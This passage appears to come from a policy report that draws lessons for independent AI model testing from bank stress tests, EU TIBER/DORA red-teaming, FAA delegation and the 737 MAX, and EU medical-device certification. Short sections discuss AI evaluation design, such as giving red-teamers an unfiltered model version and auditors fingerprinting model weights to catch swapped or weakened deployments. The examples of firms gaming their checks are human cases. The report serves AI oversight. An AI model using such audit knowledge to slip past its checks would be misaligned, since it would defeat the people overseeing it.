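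Both tests start from the same imaginary recession. The current rules for the banks' own tests are set out in eCFR's *Company-Run Stress Test Requirements for Certain U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (2014), part of the online code of federal regulations:

1. By 15 February, the Fed sends each bank a description of the recession.
2. The bank uses its own models to project its revenue, losses and capital for at least nine quarters. It must assume that it pays no dividends on ordinary shares and issues no new ones.
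3. It reports the results to the Fed by 5 April. Meanwhile, the Fed makes its own projections with its own models.
4. The Fed publishes its results, and the bank publishes a summary of its own within 15 days.

Only the Fed's stress test directly affects how much capital the bank must hold. The larger the fall in capital the Fed projects, the larger the buffer it requires. The directors must consider the bank's own test when they plan, but a flattering result doesn't lower the requirement, so the bank has less reason to cheat.

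The duties depend mainly on size.

| Holding company | Fed's test | Bank's own test |
|---|---|---|
| The largest global banks, and others with about $700 billion or more in assets | Every year | Every year |
| Most others with $250 billion or more | Every year | Every two years |
| Most with $100 billion to $250 billion | Every two years | None |
| Smaller | None | None |

Stress tests used to cover more banks. Each year the Fed tested every holding company with at least $50 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, *Supervisory and Company-Run Stress Test Requirements for Covered Companies*). Those with more than $10 billion had to run their own tests. A 2018 law raised the threshold for a bank's own test to $250 billion, made that test less frequent for many of the banks still covered, and dropped one of the required scenarios (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed Proposes Rule to Harmonize Company-Run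 Stress Testing Requirements with S. 2155*, 2019).

Under these rules, Silicon Valley Bank would not have faced a Fed stress test until 2024, according to a review led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision. The bank's average assets over four quarters, the measure the rules use, had passed $100 billion in 2021, and it collapsed in March 2023. An earlier test might not have helped, because rising interest rates had caused heavy losses on the bank's bonds and the Fed's main recession scenarios at the time did not include a sharp rise in rates. An AI law could fail in the same ways, by giving a fast-growing developer years to prepare before its first test or by testing for the wrong danger.

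Because banks and the Fed work from the same scenario, researchers can compare their results. *Becoming More Alike?* (2014), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Eric McKay of the New York Fed, compared them for 18 large banks. It attributed the differences mainly to the models and found that the results converged somewhat between 2013 and 2014. Banks may have become better at forecasting. They may also have learned what the Fed's models would produce and adjusted their own to match. If so, the second test would catch fewer of the first one's mistakes.

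In European stress tests, the banks produce the projections and supervisors check them. Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs compared the 2014 and 2016 rounds in *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018). The banks whose losses should have grown most under the 2016 scenario tended to change their models in the ways that reduced losses most. One would expect this pattern if banks chose their models with the result in mind, though it doesn't prove that any particular bank cheated.

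The Fed is making its stress test more predictable. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to seek public comment each year on its scenarios and models and to average results over two years. Banking groups had sued in 2024 for more openness and a greater say. Barr cast the only vote against and warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test, according to the Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (凤凰网, 2026). The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level.

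If the Fed discloses its models, outsiders can find mistakes in them, but banks can also learn which assets will look safe in the test. An AI testing body could compromise by publishing its methods and scoring rules and keeping only the questions secret.

The most useful feature to copy from banking is that the company's own test and the government's binding test assess the same risks, and the public can compare the results. A developer and CAISSI could each use their own questions to measure how much a model helps novices with a laboratory task. But a bank test produces a ratio that accountants have defined, using models based on decades of data about unpaid loans. AI testers have no agreed unit for loss of control and no record of past catastrophes to show whether a score of 40 is alarming. An AI model that gets new training every week also changes faster than a bank's loans.

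### Red-teaming of European financial firms

Since 2016 the Dutch central bank has overseen tests in which friendly hackers attack financial firms using the methods of real criminals and spies, according to DNB (2025). The European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a common European version of these tests, in 2018. In January 2025 the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made such tests compulsory for many important firms.

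DORA has two levels of testing. All but the smallest firms must test their critical systems at least once a year, and may use their own staff if those staff are independent. Firms that an authority selects must also undergo a full red-team attack on their live systems, normally at least every three years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules for these attacks. It covers systemically important banks and payment firms that handle more than €150 billion a year, among others, but an authority can exempt a firm whose risk doesn't justify the test.

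| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Select the firm | Public authority |
| Choose which functions to attack | The firm, with the authority's approval |
| Research likely attackers | An outside company hired by the firm |
| Carry out the attack | Outside testers hired by the firm, or sometimes its own staff |
| Pay the testers | The firm |
| Oversee the test | A test manager from the authority |
| Fix the weaknesses | The firm, under a plan it sends to the authority |

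Suppose a bank chooses its payment system as a target. It sets a "flag" for the attackers to capture, such as the ability to approve a transfer. Only a small control team and the bank's top management know about the test, so its security staff respond as they would to a real attack. The attackers get at least 12 weeks. If they cannot get past the first layer of security, the control team may give them a "leg-up", such as a password, so they can test the next one. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders replay the attack together, and the bank explains how it will fix each weakness, who is responsible and what could happen if it does nothing.

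The largest banks, those the ECB classes as significant, may use only outside testers. Other firms may use their own employees as testers if the authority approves and checks for conflicts of interest. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all employed by the firm for the previous 12 months. Every third test must use outside testers, and the research on likely attackers must always come from outside the firm.

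The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) favours outside testers because internal ones know what the firm's defences can detect, which makes the attack less realistic, and may be too used to its systems to notice weaknesses. The framework recommends adding at least an experienced outside manager to an internal team.

The bank hires and pays the testers who attack its systems, an arrangement that causes much worry when AI auditors are involved. But the authority's test manager follows every stage of the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) says a bank should not sign a contract with testers who, in the manager's opinion, don't meet the legal requirements. If the bank runs the test badly, the ECB can make the bank restart it or refuse to certify that it was done properly.

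The bank's defences are not graded pass or fail. This may make banks more willing to give attackers a fair chance, since a bank does not lose its licence over an embarrassing result alone. But the bank's regular supervisors assess the results and the plan for repairs, so the bank cannot ignore what the test finds.

The certificate also lets authorities in other EU countries recognise the test instead of repeating it. Those authorities can join as participants or observers, and banks that share computer systems can sometimes take one test together. Britain and Australia could copy this for AI. An Australian official who had watched a British test from the planning stage would have more reason to trust it than one who received only the final score.

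It's too early to say how well the compulsory scheme works. The first three-year cycle ends in January 2028. The findings are also secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether tested banks suffer fewer successful attacks.

The arrangement is still promising for AI because it needs few public staff. Each test needs a manager and at least one alternate, so ten tests would need about 20 officials, compared with 120 if a government supplied a dozen testers for each. The White House accord has no equivalent of the test manager. Adding one would make it harder for a company to choose a weak auditor or set too narrow a task.

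Leg-ups, which are help given to testers who get stuck, would also be useful in AI testing. A rule could entitle a tester who can't get past a filter to a version of the model without that filter after a set time.

Speed is the main obstacle. Preparation can take six months, followed by about four weeks of research, 12 weeks of attacks, up to ten weeks of reports and replays, and eight weeks for the repair plan. The total is roughly 60 weeks, not counting waits for approval between stages. A leading AI developer may release several models in that time. But some AI testers have had less than a week with a model, so even three weeks, a quarter of the attack period, would be a large improvement.

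A bank has a stronger selfish reason to find its own weaknesses than an AI developer does, because thieves would steal from the bank and its customers. If a model helps someone make a virus, most of the victims may have no connection with the developer. AI developers therefore probably need closer supervision than banks do under DORA. AI red-teamers also lack targets as clear as getting a bank transfer approved.

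### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Britain's MI6 chief has compared independent AI testing with safety checks on aircraft. Aviation regulators do much of that checking themselves but delegate a large part to the manufacturer's employees. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that these delegated checks can fail badly.

A new aircraft design needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which decides which questions to examine itself and which to delegate. Since 2009 Boeing has had a broad authorisation under which selected employees, who remain on its payroll, review designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. Before that, the FAA appointed such engineers individually and dealt with them more directly. By the late 2010s about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this authorisation, while the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

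Delegation is practical because the engineers know the aircraft and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them. American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, while flying many aircraft that had been through delegated checks. That is good evidence that delegation can work, although pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance crews deserve much of the credit.

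The 737 MAX included software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down if that sensor indicated the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killing another 157.

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. In an early safety assessment, the software could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021) that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had presented the software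 as a modification of an existing system, so FAA officials gave it less attention than they would have given a new one.

The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) was harsher. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within about four seconds. Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded reported undue pressure.

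The committee also criticised the FAA. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had the legal power to ground the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Giving officials a similar power over AI models would therefore not guarantee that they used it in time.

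A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reached a different view in January 2020, concluding that delegation was effective and that the FAA should keep it, with improvements. The two views are partly compatible, because delegation may work well for thousands of familiar parts and still fail when a manufacturer adds something new and describes it as routine.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

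- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and give them advisers inside the agency.
- Managers who interfere with those employees' work for the FAA expose the company to fines.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including about systems that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical new features.

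The act also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel reported in February 2024 that a reorganisation had reduced, but not eliminated, managers' opportunities to retaliate against the delegated employees. Some employees still hesitated to report problems. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some newly built aircraft, with Boeing and the agency taking alternate weeks. Officials could use such an arrangement to check whether Boeing finds fewer faults in its weeks than they do in theirs.

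The most worrying part of the MCAS case for AI is that the FAA relied on an assessment made before the system became more powerful. A government could do the same with an AI model that has gained new tools since its last test. If a law lets a company's employees run tests for the government, they need to be able to contact officials directly and be protected from their managers. California's protections for safety staff provide some of this, but those employees do not act for the state.

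Aviation regulators have advantages that AI testers lack. Their detailed standards were built up over decades of accidents, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders and learn what went wrong. A new airliner takes years to develop, and changes to it go through a controlled process. Even so, the FAA missed a danger in one piece of software that, unlike a general-purpose AI model, had a job its engineers could describe in a sentence.

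### European medical devices

The European Union sorts medical devices by risk. Manufacturers check most devices in the lowest class themselves, such as ordinary wheelchairs and simple bandages, and declare that they comply with the law. If a device in this class is sterile, takes measurements or is a reusable surgical instrument, an outside body examines that aspect of it.

Devices in the three higher classes, such as hearing aids, ventilators and pacemakers, need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private organisation that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which checks the company's quality controls and, especially for the riskiest devices, the design and clinical evidence. The government mostly supervises the notified bodies and watches for problems once products are on sale.

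The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved its quality system, but for years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its documents. Several hundred thousand women around the world received PIP implants. A British expert group led by Bruce Keogh concluded in 2012 that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence of a long-term threat to health.

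TÜV Rheinland's inspectors announced their visits in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration had already inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and found serious manufacturing faults in a different type of implant, but PIP went on selling in Europe for another decade.

The certifier's legal responsibility was unclear. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the old rules, a certifier (known as a "notified body") had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, but had to act if it saw evidence of a problem. French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and an appeal court held in 2021 that it had. A law on AI auditors should specify whether they must test the model or may rely on the company's documents.

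PIP deceived its certifier, but other certifiers seemed too willing to please manufacturers. In 2012 the journalist Deborah Cohen described in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, how undercover reporters had sought approval for an invented hip replacement, modelled on a real one that its manufacturer had recalled after it harmed patients. They found a notified body that was prepared to accept the design. This was one investigation, not an industry survey, but one would expect such behaviour when manufacturers can choose their certifier.

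The EU responded by supervising certifiers (notified bodies) more closely and then passing a stricter law, which began to apply in May 2021. Certifiers had to apply again for approval and must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Manufacturers of the riskiest devices need stronger clinical evidence.

The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices before the clean-up, but only about 20 had approval under the new law when it took effect. More than 20,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and manufacturers warned that hospitals would lose safe products because nobody was free to examine them. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines, on certain conditions, to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. The number of approved bodies has since risen to about 50.

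Illinois could have the same trouble in 2028, when its compulsory AI audits begin, because few private bodies can lead one today. The European delay suggests that when certifiers fall behind on products people already depend on, legislators let those products stay on sale. An AI law could instead start with the few most capable models and add others as the number of qualified auditors grows, so that audits of the most dangerous models are not delayed by audits of the rest.

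Surprise checks would also work well for AI, and checking that the product in use is the one approved would be easier for AI than for implants. PIP sold implants that differed from those its certifier had approved. An auditor could record a digital fingerprint of an AI model's weights and later check, without notice, that the company's servers were running the same file. This would not reveal a weakened filter or a new tool, so the auditor would have to check those separately.

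Device certifiers can also wait for evidence, which AI evaluators usually can't do. A new hip implant may go through months or years of clinical study, and national registries can then record how often surgeons have to replace it. A developer can release an AI model to millions of people in a day, but surgeons fit implants one at a time, so doctors may notice a high failure rate after a few hundred operations and stop using the product.
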